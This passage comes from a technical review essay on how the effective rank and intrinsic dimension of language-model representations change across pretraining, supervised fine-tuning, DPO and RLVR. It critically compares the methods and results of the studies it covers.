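- With squared error in place of cross-entropy, it rose and soon levelled off, whether or not the classes were equally common. When they weren't, the model learned only the most frequent ones.

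A likely reason for the last result is that squared error sets a target value for each score, so the vectors stop growing once the scores reach their targets. But cross-entropy can always fall a little further if the vectors get longer.

These controls show what the toy model needs to contract, but a transformer may need something different. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model's assumptions of linear features and non-interfering inputs are both unrealistic.

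Some evidence suggests that token frequency shapes real models in a similar way. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) followed each token's starting vector across checkpoints, leaving out the earliest part of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. EuroBERT's developers balanced the languages in its training data, which makes it a little like the toy model with equal classes. But EuroBERT also learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, which Bernas and colleagues mention as another possible explanation.

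The second piece of evidence is behavioural and comes from controlled experiments in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), where models learned to compare entities, for example countries by area. When the training text mentioned a few entities very often and most only rarely, as natural text does, the models went through a phase of relying on how frequent an entity was. Both results make the toy model's account more plausible, but neither shows that uneven frequencies cause the contraction in a language model.

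### Dimensionality across layers

Dimensionality also changes from layer to layer within a single checkpoint. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer of five 32-layer models. They applied the GRIDE estimator to the hidden states of the last tokens of 20-word passages from three collections of text. The estimates were in the tens, although the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, intrinsic dimension started rising around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another, usually smaller, peak near the final layer.

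The peak seems to come from processing language. It was absent in untrained models, and the intrinsic dimension stayed low when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the passages. They also trained small classifiers on each layer's hidden states to see what information was available there. Around the start of the peak, classifiers became worse at recovering sentence length. Within the peak, they reached or nearly reached their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and implausible sequences of events. Accuracy at classifying sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage where a model first forms a full analysis of the text's grammar and meaning.

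Models whose peak began earlier were better at predicting the next token. The correlation between the peak's starting layer and average surprisal (the negative log probability of the actual next token) was 0.65 (p = 0.01). Models with a higher peak also tended to predict better, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.46 (p = 0.09). Both correlations use 15 data points, one for each combination of model and text collection, but these come from only five models. A single unusual model, such as OPT with its late peak, could account for much of the result.

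The peak itself is easier to reproduce. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers of every model tested, using TwoNN and 100-word passages. It also reports a late second peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. It is less certain what these peaks measure. Schulte and Rügamer argue that a rise from one layer to the next can't be a rise in true intrinsic dimension.

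The choice of passages also affects the estimates. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions across nearly all layers of Qwen3-8B. When they matched the two groups for the number of distinct words and the number of examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

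Their explanation is that hidden states for the same final word cluster together. If 10,000 passages end in 100 different nouns, with 100 passages per noun, an estimator that looks at fewer than 100 neighbours mostly measures how one word varies between contexts, while one that compares the 100th neighbour with the 200th measures how different words relate to each other. Comparing numbers between studies that use different passages or neighbourhood sizes is therefore risky. Comparing checkpoints on the same passages is safer, although the clusters could tighten or loosen during training.

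### Intrinsic dimension and other measures over training

Studies with other measures also find large changes very early in pretraining. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, applied TwoNN to checkpoints of three Pythia models. Intrinsic dimension changed abruptly near step 1,000 of 143,000, when scores on language tasks began to rise. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, found a rapid early drop in the intrinsic dimension of the starting vectors that a model looks up for its tokens. These vectors don't depend on context, so the drop may not have the same cause as the collapse in the last layer.

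In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the participation ratio of all the hidden states within one document, whereas most other studies take one hidden state from each of many documents. They note that the ratio's changes over training resemble the fall and rise in effective rank that Li and colleagues found. In Pythia-1.4B, they also found a sudden change between steps 256 and 512. Before this change, a document's geometry drifted from layer to layer much as it does in a random network. Afterwards, it settled into a narrow range in the deeper layers, as it does in fully trained models.

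Studies agree less about the contraction. Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia-6.9B rose in every layer over training and was highest at the end, whereas Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of Pythia models fell late in training. Both findings can be right because the two measures differ. If a cloud of points stretches to ten times its length in one direction, variance concentrates there and the effective rank falls, but locating a point still takes the same number of coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension is unchanged. A fall in effective rank therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has discarded information.

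Some estimates of intrinsic dimension also disagree with each other. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) reports that intrinsic dimension, averaged across layers, rose sharply early in training and then declined. So the late contraction is well supported for the spectrum of hidden states but unsettled for intrinsic dimension.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It estimated how much information the hidden states contained about the input tokens and about the tokens that followed. In OLMo-2 7B, information about the following tokens increased first, and information about the input then decreased at roughly the time the loss began to level off. The 32B model showed a similar pattern.

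This order of expansion and compression matches Li and colleagues' findings except in the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B. In Conklin and colleagues' measurements, it expanded and then oscillated without compressing much, while in Li and colleagues' measurements its effective rank contracted. The two results don't directly conflict, because Conklin and colleagues average over all layers and ignore the lengths of the hidden states, but they show that "compression" can mean different things even for the same checkpoints.

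### The base model as a starting point

Effective rank can keep changing after the contraction. Li and colleagues saw further rises and falls late in the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B. A base model's effective rank may therefore be rising or falling when fine-tuning starts, and part of the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning might have appeared with more pretraining alone. This drift is probably small, because fine-tuning usually involves far fewer tokens than pretraining. Researchers could check by continuing to pretrain the same checkpoint for the same number of steps and comparing the results. The choice of checkpoint also affects the outcome, as Li and colleagues found when they applied SFT to checkpoints from different points in pretraining.

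In the experiments in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, the effect of training on time series depended heavily on the model's starting point. A randomly initialised model lost effective rank throughout the network, while a model first trained on language lost it in the early and late layers but gained it in the middle ones. The measured change depended just as much on the data used to measure it. The pretrained model's average effective rank fell only moderately on time series, but on ordinary text it dropped from about 165 to 25, and the model became worse at predicting text. Measuring effective rank only on time series would have missed most of this change.

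Conklin and colleagues offer early evidence on how post-training compares with pretraining. In two model families, post-training could increase the information that hidden states carried about which of two responses people preferred, while the information about the input barely changed. They suggest that pretraining broadly compresses the representations and post-training edits what they contain.

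## What supervised fine-tuning does to dimensionality

Li and colleagues followed one model, Tülu 3.1, through all of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI built it from the base model Llama 3.1 8B by applying SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Li and colleagues reran the SFT and DPO stages with the institute's published code and settings to get checkpoints from within each stage. They then measured effective rank at the last layer on web passages, as they had for pretraining.

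Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO, and fell during RLVR. This result comes from one training run of one model, and Li and colleagues draw conclusions only from the direction of the change. The rise doesn't necessarily mean the model's main directions changed much, since weak directions can also raise effective rank.

SFT trains a model on responses to instructions, but these passages came from ordinary web pages and contained no chat template. So at least some of the changes SFT made to the model extend beyond conversations.

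Li and colleagues suggest that the expansion comes from memorising the training examples. They also see it as evidence of "lazy" learning, in which a training step on one example changes the model's output for that example and hardly affects its output for others. A model that learns each example separately might well need many directions to keep them apart. But they didn't measure how much training on one example affects the others, and this explanation doesn't clearly predict their result, because if training on an example changed only the output for that example, the hidden states of unrelated web passages should barely move.

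In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues wrote that SFT "drives" an expansion and that such shifts explain the changes in a model's behaviour. They softened both claims in the published version, writing that SFT "typically drives" the expansion and that the shifts potentially explain the behaviour. The result comes from a single run, which is weak support even for "typically".

### Two instruction datasets

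To test whether expansion goes along with poorer generalisation, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B, starting from checkpoints at different points in its pretraining. They used two datasets. One was Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people had chosen the better of two responses. They kept only the chosen responses, about 161,000 examples. The other was a set of about 17,700 examples from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates learning from human feedback. They trained for two epochs, or passes through the data, and used five random seeds.

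After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoints with more pretraining had lower loss on held-out examples from that dataset but higher loss on AlpacaFarm examples. Li and colleagues describe the AlpacaFarm loss as rising in one part of their paper and as levelling off in another, so this trend may be weak.

Li and colleagues then compared the two fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model judges which of two answers to an instruction is better. They used Cohere's Command A as the judge. The model trained on Anthropic-HH won 14% of comparisons when the base model had relatively little pretraining, and 9% when it had more. The base model's effective rank rose over the same checkpoints. They conclude that base models with long pretraining and high effective rank are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning dataset, which makes the outputs of the two fine-tuned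 models easier to tell apart.

But a win rate only measures one model relative to another, so it would also fall if the Anthropic-HH model's answers stayed equally good across checkpoints while the AlpacaFarm model's improved. Comparing both with a fixed third model would show whether the Anthropic-HH model's answers got worse.

The comparison also favored AlpacaFarm, which Li and colleagues included as a positive control because they expected a model trained on it to do well on AlpacaEval. Anthropic-HH was about nine times larger, so after two epochs on each dataset, the models differed in the amount of training as well as its content. Developers don't normally use Anthropic-HH for SFT, and its responses may be worse by the judge's standards. If so, a base model that learns to imitate them more accurately would lose more often, even if it were no more sensitive to the choice of dataset than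 before.

The experiment provides even less evidence about effective rank, because more pretraining changes nearly everything else about a model too. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Springer and colleagues that very long pretraining can make a model overly sensitive to changes in its weights. That could explain the results without any role for effective rank. Fine-tuning checkpoints from a part of pretraining in which effective rank falls could help separate the two explanations. The win rate should recover there if high effective rank causes the sensitivity, but keep falling if long pretraining causes it.

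The effective rank in this experiment is that of the base model before SFT, so the experiment can't show that the expansion during SFT makes a model less robust. To test that, researchers would need to measure how much effective rank rises in each fine-tuning run and check whether the models with larger rises do worse on unfamiliar instructions.

### Lower dimension on familiar text

*Less is More* (Ruppik and colleagues, 2025) gets a different result by estimating the intrinsic dimension around each token separately. It takes 60,000 token vectors from a model's last layer, finds the 128 nearest neighbours of each one, and applies the TwoNN estimator to each neighbourhood. The mean local dimension is the average of these estimates.

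Ruppik and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues between people on practical tasks. They kept the same fill-in-the-word objective. Local dimension on new MultiWOZ text fell by 1.19 standard deviations, measured against the variation between tokens. On Wikipedia articles and Reddit comments about Tesla, the difference was only about 0.1. When they fine-tuned on the Reddit comments instead, local dimension fell on Reddit and barely changed on two sets of dialogues. The drop on text similar to the training data appeared in every layer and was largest in the middle and last ones.

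This was not instruction tuning, and RoBERTa works differently from a chatbot. Ruppik and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2-medium, which predicts the next token as current models do. After training on MultiWOZ, it showed the same pattern as RoBERTa. Training on Wikipedia instead lowered its local dimension on Wikipedia but raised it on MultiWOZ and Reddit, with the same measure at the same layer.

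The meaning of the drop is less certain. Hidden states of the same word tend to cluster, so a neighbourhood of 128 vectors may often contain many uses of one word. A word like "book" probably has a narrower range of uses in the MultiWOZ dialogues than on the web. A model that has learned this could represent each use with fewer degrees of freedom, which would lower the local dimension even if the arrangement of different words stayed the same.

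Ruppik and colleagues also found that the dimension can fall and then rise within one fine-tuning run. They trained BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, to recognise emotions in dialogue. Its mean local dimension dropped from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first epoch, then climbed to about 8 over the rest of the eight-epoch run. During the climb, the loss kept falling on the training data but rose sharply on new data, the usual sign of overfitting. They suggest that the dimension falls when the model is learning in a way that generalises and rises when it is memorising.

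### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Janapati and Ji found a similar fall and rise in larger models. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B on eight language tasks, such as classifying news articles or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples per task. Intrinsic dimension sometimes fell early in training but generally rose afterward, mostly in the later layers.

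Janapati and Ji note that their models tended to overfit after four epochs, which probably caused part of that rise. This gives some support to the idea that memorisation expands representations. But they didn't find that intrinsic dimension tracked accuracy in general, and large gains in accuracy on new examples sometimes came with a drop in dimension.

A second experiment stopped fine-tuning after four epochs and compared the results with in-context learning, where the prompt contains solved examples and the model's weights stay the same. It covered four models, with up to ten examples in each prompt. Fine-tuned models had about the same intrinsic dimension as the original models given no examples. Prompts with five or more examples gave a higher dimension.

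Fine-tuning improved accuracy more than adding examples to the prompt did, but it barely changed intrinsic dimension. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, average accuracy was 52% without examples, 59% with ten examples in the prompt and 76% after fine-tuning. A small change in dimensionality is therefore poor evidence that a model learned little.

The dimension may be higher with examples in the prompt simply because the examples varied. Janapati and Ji drew a random set of examples for each prompt, so the prompts differed in their examples as well as their questions. If the last hidden state retains some trace of the examples, this variation adds degrees of freedom to the cloud of hidden states. They checked whether reusing the same examples across prompts affected their results and found no real difference, but the examples still varied between prompts in that check.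 Giving every prompt the same examples in the same order would remove this variation.

Janapati and Ji's comparison also conflicts with earlier work. They report that Doimo and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally gave a higher intrinsic dimension than in-context learning when models answered questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Janapati and Ji also included MMLU among their tasks, so the choice of benchmark alone can't explain the disagreement.

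### Base models and their instruct versions

Many developers publish both a base model and an "instruct" version, so researchers can compare the two without training anything. But the instruct version has usually gone through preference training, and often reinforcement learning, as well as SFT. A difference between the two therefore can't be attributed to SFT, and the absence of a difference could mean that the effects of two stages cancelled out. This is plausible because effective rank rose in two of Tülu's stages and fell in the third.

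Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared eight such pairs, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The main set of prompts had 14 questions, each in 16 versions that differed in wording, formatting instructions or irrelevant opening text. Every answer was a single token, such as "Yes" or "B". Guda took the hidden state at the end of each prompt and removed its component along the output vector of the token the model was about to predict.

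The method then groups the remaining directions by how much the representations vary along them between prompts. The few directions with the most variation form a group called D, the next few form S, and the thousands of others form F. Guda sets the number of directions in D to the participation ratio of the cloud that remains after the first step, rounded to a whole number.

Guda measured D and S at five depths in each model, so Guda's term for them, "prediction-proximal", does not mean near the last layer. D is also perpendicular to the predicted token's output vector by construction. The name still has some experimental support. When Guda kept scrambling the directions in D while a model wrote, the text usually changed from the first token, whereas scrambling S typically took about three tokens to have an effect.

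The instruct version had fewer directions in D in seven of the eight pairs. Across models, the number ranged from 2 to 18 before tuning and from 4 to 8 after. But the participation ratio within D fell in five pairs and rose in three, and Guda reports no systematic shift. The clearest change was in F, whose participation ratio was lower in all eight instruct models, falling from about 55 to 42 on average. So instruct models seem to use fewer dimensions on these prompts, but the evidence is at least as strong far from the prediction as near it.

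The design of the prompts may explain much of this. After tuning, hidden states depended less on a question's wording. Within D, the effect of a paraphrase reached 0.26 standard deviations in the base models and at most 0.063 in the instruct models. Prompts with the same question also clustered more tightly in all eight pairs. If a model ignored the 16 versions completely, the 224 prompts would collapse onto 14 points, which can span at most 13 directions. A fall in dimension could therefore mean that the model has learned to ignore differences that don't matter. Web passages differ in ways that matter for predicting the next word, so there's no reason to expect the same fall there.

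The change in geometry can also be small. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared how base and instruct models represent 21 emotional states, including "afraid", "proud" and "neutral". For each emotion, Jeong averaged the hidden states at the end of short passages about it, then subtracted the average over all 21 emotions. The cosine similarities between the 210 pairs of resulting vectors describe how the emotions are arranged. These similarities don't measure dimensionality, but they can reveal changes that dimensionality measures miss, such as a swap of the vectors for "happy" and "angry".

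In five model families with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the arrangement hardly changed. The rank correlation between the base and instruct similarities was 0.985 for Mistral 7B, 0.975 for Qwen 2.5, 0.950 for Llama 3.1, 0.922 for SmolLM2 and 0.918 for Llama 3.2. It was only 0.190 for Gemma-3 1B, the sixth and smallest model. In that model, the layer that best separated the emotions moved from layer 9 to 15 of 26. Jeong suggests that RLHF reorganises representations only if pretraining has left them immature. But the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF, and the hypothesis is based on one outlier.

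There are also technical reasons to doubt the Gemma-3 result. Jeong ran the models with 16-bit numbers, and the base model's calculations broke down from about layer 12 onwards. Layer 15 could not have been chosen for the base model, so the apparent move may be partly an artefact. Even in the layer that Jeong used, the hidden states of unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Jeong acknowledges that cosine comparisons become unreliable when hidden states are this closely aligned. The base model had a correlation of only about 0.2 with every other model in the study, so its low correlation with its own instruct version may be weak evidence about the effects of training. Repeating the measurement at higher precision would help to check the result.

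The stability of the other five families doesn't mean that their behaviour stayed the same. Jeong also compared two instruct models from different families, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had similar representations of emotion but behaved very differently. The correlation between their emotion similarities was 0.81, but when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen gave up its correct answer in 80% of cases and Llama in 20%.

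### Why the directions differ

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things on different texts.

| Study | Object measured | Text used | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank of last-layer hidden states | Web passages | Steady rise during SFT |
| Ruppik and colleagues | Local intrinsic dimension of token vectors | Text like the fine-tuning data | Fall |
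| Ruppik and colleagues | Local intrinsic dimension of token vectors | Other text | Usually almost none; a rise for GPT-2 tuned on Wikipedia |
| Janapati and Ji | Intrinsic dimension at each layer and on average | Prompts for the trained task | Sometimes an early fall, then usually a rise; little net change after four epochs |
| Guda | Participation ratio and number of directions | Reworded short-answer questions | Fewer directions in D in 7 of 8 pairs; lower ratio in F in all 8 |
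| Jeong | Similarities between emotion vectors | Passages about emotions | Little change in five families, large change in Gemma-3 1B |

Effective rank can rise while local dimension falls. Suppose the hidden states form ten tight, well-separated clusters whose centres lie along a straight line. The line holds 99% of the variance, and variation inside the clusters accounts for the other 1%, split evenly among ten other directions. The effective rank is about 1.1, but the local dimension is 10 because a point's nearest neighbours are all in its own cluster. Training then makes the centres equidistant, which requires nine directions, and confines the variation inside the clusters to two directions without changing its total. The effective rank rises to about 9.4 and the local dimension falls to 2. Something like this could happen if SFT teaches a model to separate types of request more clearly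 and to treat requests of the same type more alike.

The choice of text may matter even more than the choice of measure, as the GPT-2 result shows. FineWeb passages differ a good deal from the instructions and responses in Tülu's SFT data, so they are more like the unfamiliar text on which GPT-2's dimension rose. Guda's short questions look more like an instruct model's training data, and on them the number of dimensions mostly fell. This explanation fits both results, but it is a guess, because the two studies also differ in their models, measures and training stages.

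The choice of layer could also affect whether measured dimensionality rises or falls. Li and colleagues measured only the last layer during post-training, whereas Guda averaged over five depths. Janapati and Ji found larger changes in later layers, so an average over the whole network would understate a change concentrated near the end.

The training also differed in scale. Tülu's SFT data contains hundreds of thousands of prompts on many subjects, while Janapati and Ji used 1,000 examples of one narrow task and updated the weights only through LoRA. Learning to write code, answer questions and hold conversations may require a model to reorganise its representations more than learning to choose between "yes" and "no" does.

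Researchers could test these explanations fairly easily on the Tülu checkpoints by calculating both effective rank and local dimension at several layers, once on web passages and once on held-out instructions from the SFT data. If the choice of text explains the disagreement, both measures should rise on the web passages and fall on the instructions. If the choice of measure explains it, effective rank should rise and local dimension should fall on both kinds of text.

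## What preference training and reinforcement learning do to dimensionality

Li and colleagues explain the steady rise in effective rank during the DPO stage of the Tülu run by comparing DPO with contrastive learning, a way of training image models without labels. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the model to give the copies similar vectors and to give different photographs dissimilar ones. Earlier studies of image models had found that contrastive learning raises dimensionality.

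### DPO as a contrastive loss

The comparison rests on a short piece of algebra. Write r̂(y) for β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the reward that DPO implicitly gives to a response. The DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l is then −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)). Since σ(a − b) = 1/(1 + e^(b−a)) = e^a/(e^a + e^b), the loss equals

−log [ exp(r̂(y_w)) / ( exp(r̂(y_w)) + exp(r̂(y_l)) ) ]

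A contrastive loss with K negative examples is

−log [ exp(s₊) / ( exp(s₊) + Σ_{k=1}^{K} exp(s_k) ) ]

where s₊ is the score of a matching pair and s_1, …, s_K are the scores of mismatched pairs. DPO has the same form with K = 1. The preferred response plays the part of the match, and the rejected response is the only negative.

With one negative, a contrastive loss is logistic regression on a difference of scores, as is the loss that fits a reward model in RLHF, but this shared form doesn't explain much about dimensionality. SimCLR probably raises dimensionality because its score is the similarity of two representations, so lowering the score of a mismatched pair moves two vectors apart. A DPO score is the change in the log probability of a whole response, which can grow without the hidden states spreading out. If the hidden states vary equally in 100 directions, one of which separates preferred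 from rejected responses, stretching them tenfold along that direction would lower the DPO loss but cut the effective rank from 100 to about 20.

SimCLR's negatives also differ from DPO's. SimCLR compares each photograph with many unrelated ones, whereas DPO compares only two responses to the same prompt. Li and colleagues measured the spread across unrelated web passages, which DPO's loss does not directly push apart. Even for images, a contrastive loss doesn't guarantee a lasting rise in dimensionality. In an experiment with five random seeds, *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports that contrastive runs started at a higher effective rank but did not stabilise without an extra term in the loss.

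A simpler explanation is that effective rank rises with further training on a limited set of examples, whatever the loss function. Effective rank also rose in SFT, which uses no negatives. As an extreme case, Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the same eight examples for 1,000 steps. Its loss on held-out text was 75% higher than after normal fine-tuning, and its effective rank was nearly twice as high (329 compared with 175). The result held across three seeds. It gives some support to Li and colleagues' idea that memorising examples expands representations, and it shows that representations can expand even when the model is seriously damaged.

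Researchers could isolate the effect of the rejected responses by training one copy of the Tülu SFT checkpoint with DPO and another with SFT on only the preferred responses, for the same number of steps. If effective rank rose equally in both, DPO's contrastive loss would not be the cause.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*. They put models through several rounds of fine-tuning, mostly with LoRA, and measured each checkpoint on the same 12,000 prompt-response pairs. In one sequence of four SFT stages, effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 of its maximum. They also report that preference training made hidden states point in more similar directions.

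This is weak evidence against the Tülu result. The effective rank figures come from one unnamed model family, have no error bars and don't include a preference stage. The starting value of 0.74 also looks surprisingly high, since Wang calculated the same ratio for Qwen3-0.6B before fine-tuning and got 0.19 at the last layer. Liu and colleagues write that the score on the trained tasks improved at every stage, but in their table it falls from 67.5 to 66.9 after training on code.

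### Narrower answers, wider representations

The expansion under DPO is puzzling because preference training is known to make a model's answers less varied. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace this to the objective itself. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, and the reference model gives both the same probability. A reward model fitted to these ratings gives A a reward higher by ln(0.8/0.2), so exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 4. The ideal policy for RLHF and DPO multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), which gives

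π(A)/π(B) = 4^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so a preference shared by four in five raters becomes a near certainty.

Slocum and colleagues point out that the KL penalty does two jobs at once, because

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The entropy H(π) rewards variety, and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) penalises responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. When developers lower β to let the model move away from the reference, they also lower the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own coefficient, α. With α = 1 and a neutral reference, the ideal policy would choose A 80% of the time.

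Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, but experiments show the same tendency. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to invent a random person. More than 10% of these people had the first name Astrid. DPO reduced variety, and reduced it more when the training pairs were sampled from the model during training than when they came from a fixed set. Their alternative method keeps the DPO loss but uses a rare good response as the preferred one and a common bad response as the rejected one. It made the invented people up to 45.6% more varied than DPO did with pairs sampled during training. Both methods use the same contrastive form, so the form of the loss alone can't determine how varied the outputs become.

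None of this contradicts a rise in effective rank. Text diversity is the range of responses to a single prompt, while Li and colleagues compute effective rank across many prompts, using one hidden state from each without sampling responses. A model that gives each of 1,000 questions its own fixed answer has no diversity, but its hidden states must differ enough between questions to produce 1,000 answers. If a model instead ignores the question and picks one of those answers at random, its diversity is as high as possible, yet all its hidden states before the answer could be identical.

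A model can also become more certain with no change in effective rank. Doubling every final hidden state doubles the gap between any two tokens' scores. In a choice between two tokens, this would change probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12. The effective rank stays the same because each direction keeps its share of the variance.

Li and colleagues suggest that the expansion under SFT and DPO may encourage "exploratory behavior". The studies of text diversity make this doubtful for DPO. A direct test would sample, say, 100 responses to each prompt at every DPO checkpoint and split the variance of the hidden states into variance between prompts and variance among responses to the same prompt. Preference training could plausibly increase the former while reducing the latter.

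### A shift that effective rank can't detect

Some changes to a model's hidden states can ruin its output without changing the states' effective rank. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that made the Tülu measurements, found such a change in preference training. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. The loss compared responses by their average log probability per token.

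Training succeeded by the usual metrics, and the model gave the best response the highest score on 99.5% of 600 new lists. But 96% of the samples it generated were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated the fragment "textt". The same kind of collapse appeared in 14 of 17 base models within six times the original training budget. Most of them repeated a single token, while Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of the word "crash".

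The cause was a shift in the final hidden states. For each position t in a response, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues subtracted the base model's hidden state from the trained model's and split the difference into two parts:

h_t − h_t^base = b + r_t

Here b is the average difference over all positions and responses, and r_t is what remains at position t. The shift b was nearly the same for every prompt. It was also similar for preferred and rejected responses, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

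This kind of shift barely changes a ranking loss, which depends only on differences between scores. In four collapsing runs, adding b to the base model's hidden states lowered the log probability of both preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7. Adding b also raised the score of one token at every position. Once that increase exceeded the lead of the base model's top token, the unwanted token could replace it.

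This result has good causal evidence, unlike most results about hidden states. When Li, Javanmardi and colleagues added b to the final hidden states of an untrained copy of the base model, the model collapsed on every held-out prompt, while adding random vectors of the same length did not cause collapse. They also reversed the collapse in the trained model by subtracting half of b's contribution to the scores as it generated text, which cut the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

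The first of these tests shows why effective rank can fail to detect collapse. Centring removes any vector added to every hidden state, so the base model and the copy that repeats one token have exactly the same effective rank on any fixed set of texts. In a model that has collapsed through training, any change in effective rank comes from the remaining part r_t, not from the part that causes the collapse.

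Leaving out centring would make the shift visible, but it can also reverse the trend. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B from a healthy checkpoint with a learning rate 15 times too high. The singular-value version of effective rank fell in all three seeds without centring but rose in two of them with it. Centring could also help reconcile the Tülu expansion with the more similar directions that Liu and colleagues report, since a shared shift makes hidden states point the same way without reducing their spread around the average.

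Standard DPO did not cause a collapse. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues compared the losses on Llama-2-7B with UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They attribute the difference to how far each loss pushes the two responses apart. The gradient of a logistic loss falls to about 1% of its starting value once the scaled gap between the responses reaches 5. Their per-token loss multiplies the average gap by β = 0.12, so it keeps pushing until the gap is 5/0.12, or about 42 per token. DPO adds up the gap over the whole response, so with β = 0.1 and an average of 182 tokens, it stops at 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 per token. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, averages over tokens and has no reference model.

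| Training loss | Gap per token at which pushing nearly stops | Length of b | b's gain relative to the base model's preference | Repetitive or nearly empty samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, three times as long | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% |
| DPO, three times as long | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% |

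Repetition depended more on the direction of the shift than on its length. SimPO's first run had the longest shift in the table but almost no repetition, because the shift didn't favour any single token strongly enough to cause it. Its samples were still poor, often strings of unrelated words, and an outside reward model scored the base model's samples higher on about nine prompts in ten.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also produce a shared shift. In a control run with SFT alone, b reached a length of 56 without causing a collapse. So the Tülu model's hidden states may well have shifted during both SFT and DPO, and the centred measurements would not show it.

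### The contraction under RLVR

Effective rank falls steadily during RLVR, the last stage of the Tülu run. Li and colleagues link this fall to a loss of exploration, in which the model tries a smaller range of solutions. Their evidence comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct.

Drawing exactly k responses gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number N, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

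pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four responses, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs, and three of them leave out the correct one. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 3/6, or 50%. A benchmark score is the average of this value over all its problems.

Training can raise a model's pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, a model solves the easier one in 50% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%. But with 64 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves the easier problem and has a 73% chance of solving the harder one, so pass@64 falls from about 86% to 50%.

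Li and colleagues found a crossover of this kind on AMC-23, a set of problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, by sampling 512 responses per problem. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better at pass@16 than it had after DPO, but at pass@256 it did worse than both the DPO model and an earlier RLVR checkpoint. They see this as support for an earlier argument by Yue and colleagues that RLVR strengthens some of a base model's existing behaviours while reducing exploration. *SPS* (2026) counts a model as exploring only if training enlarges the set of problems it can solve, estimated with pass@128.

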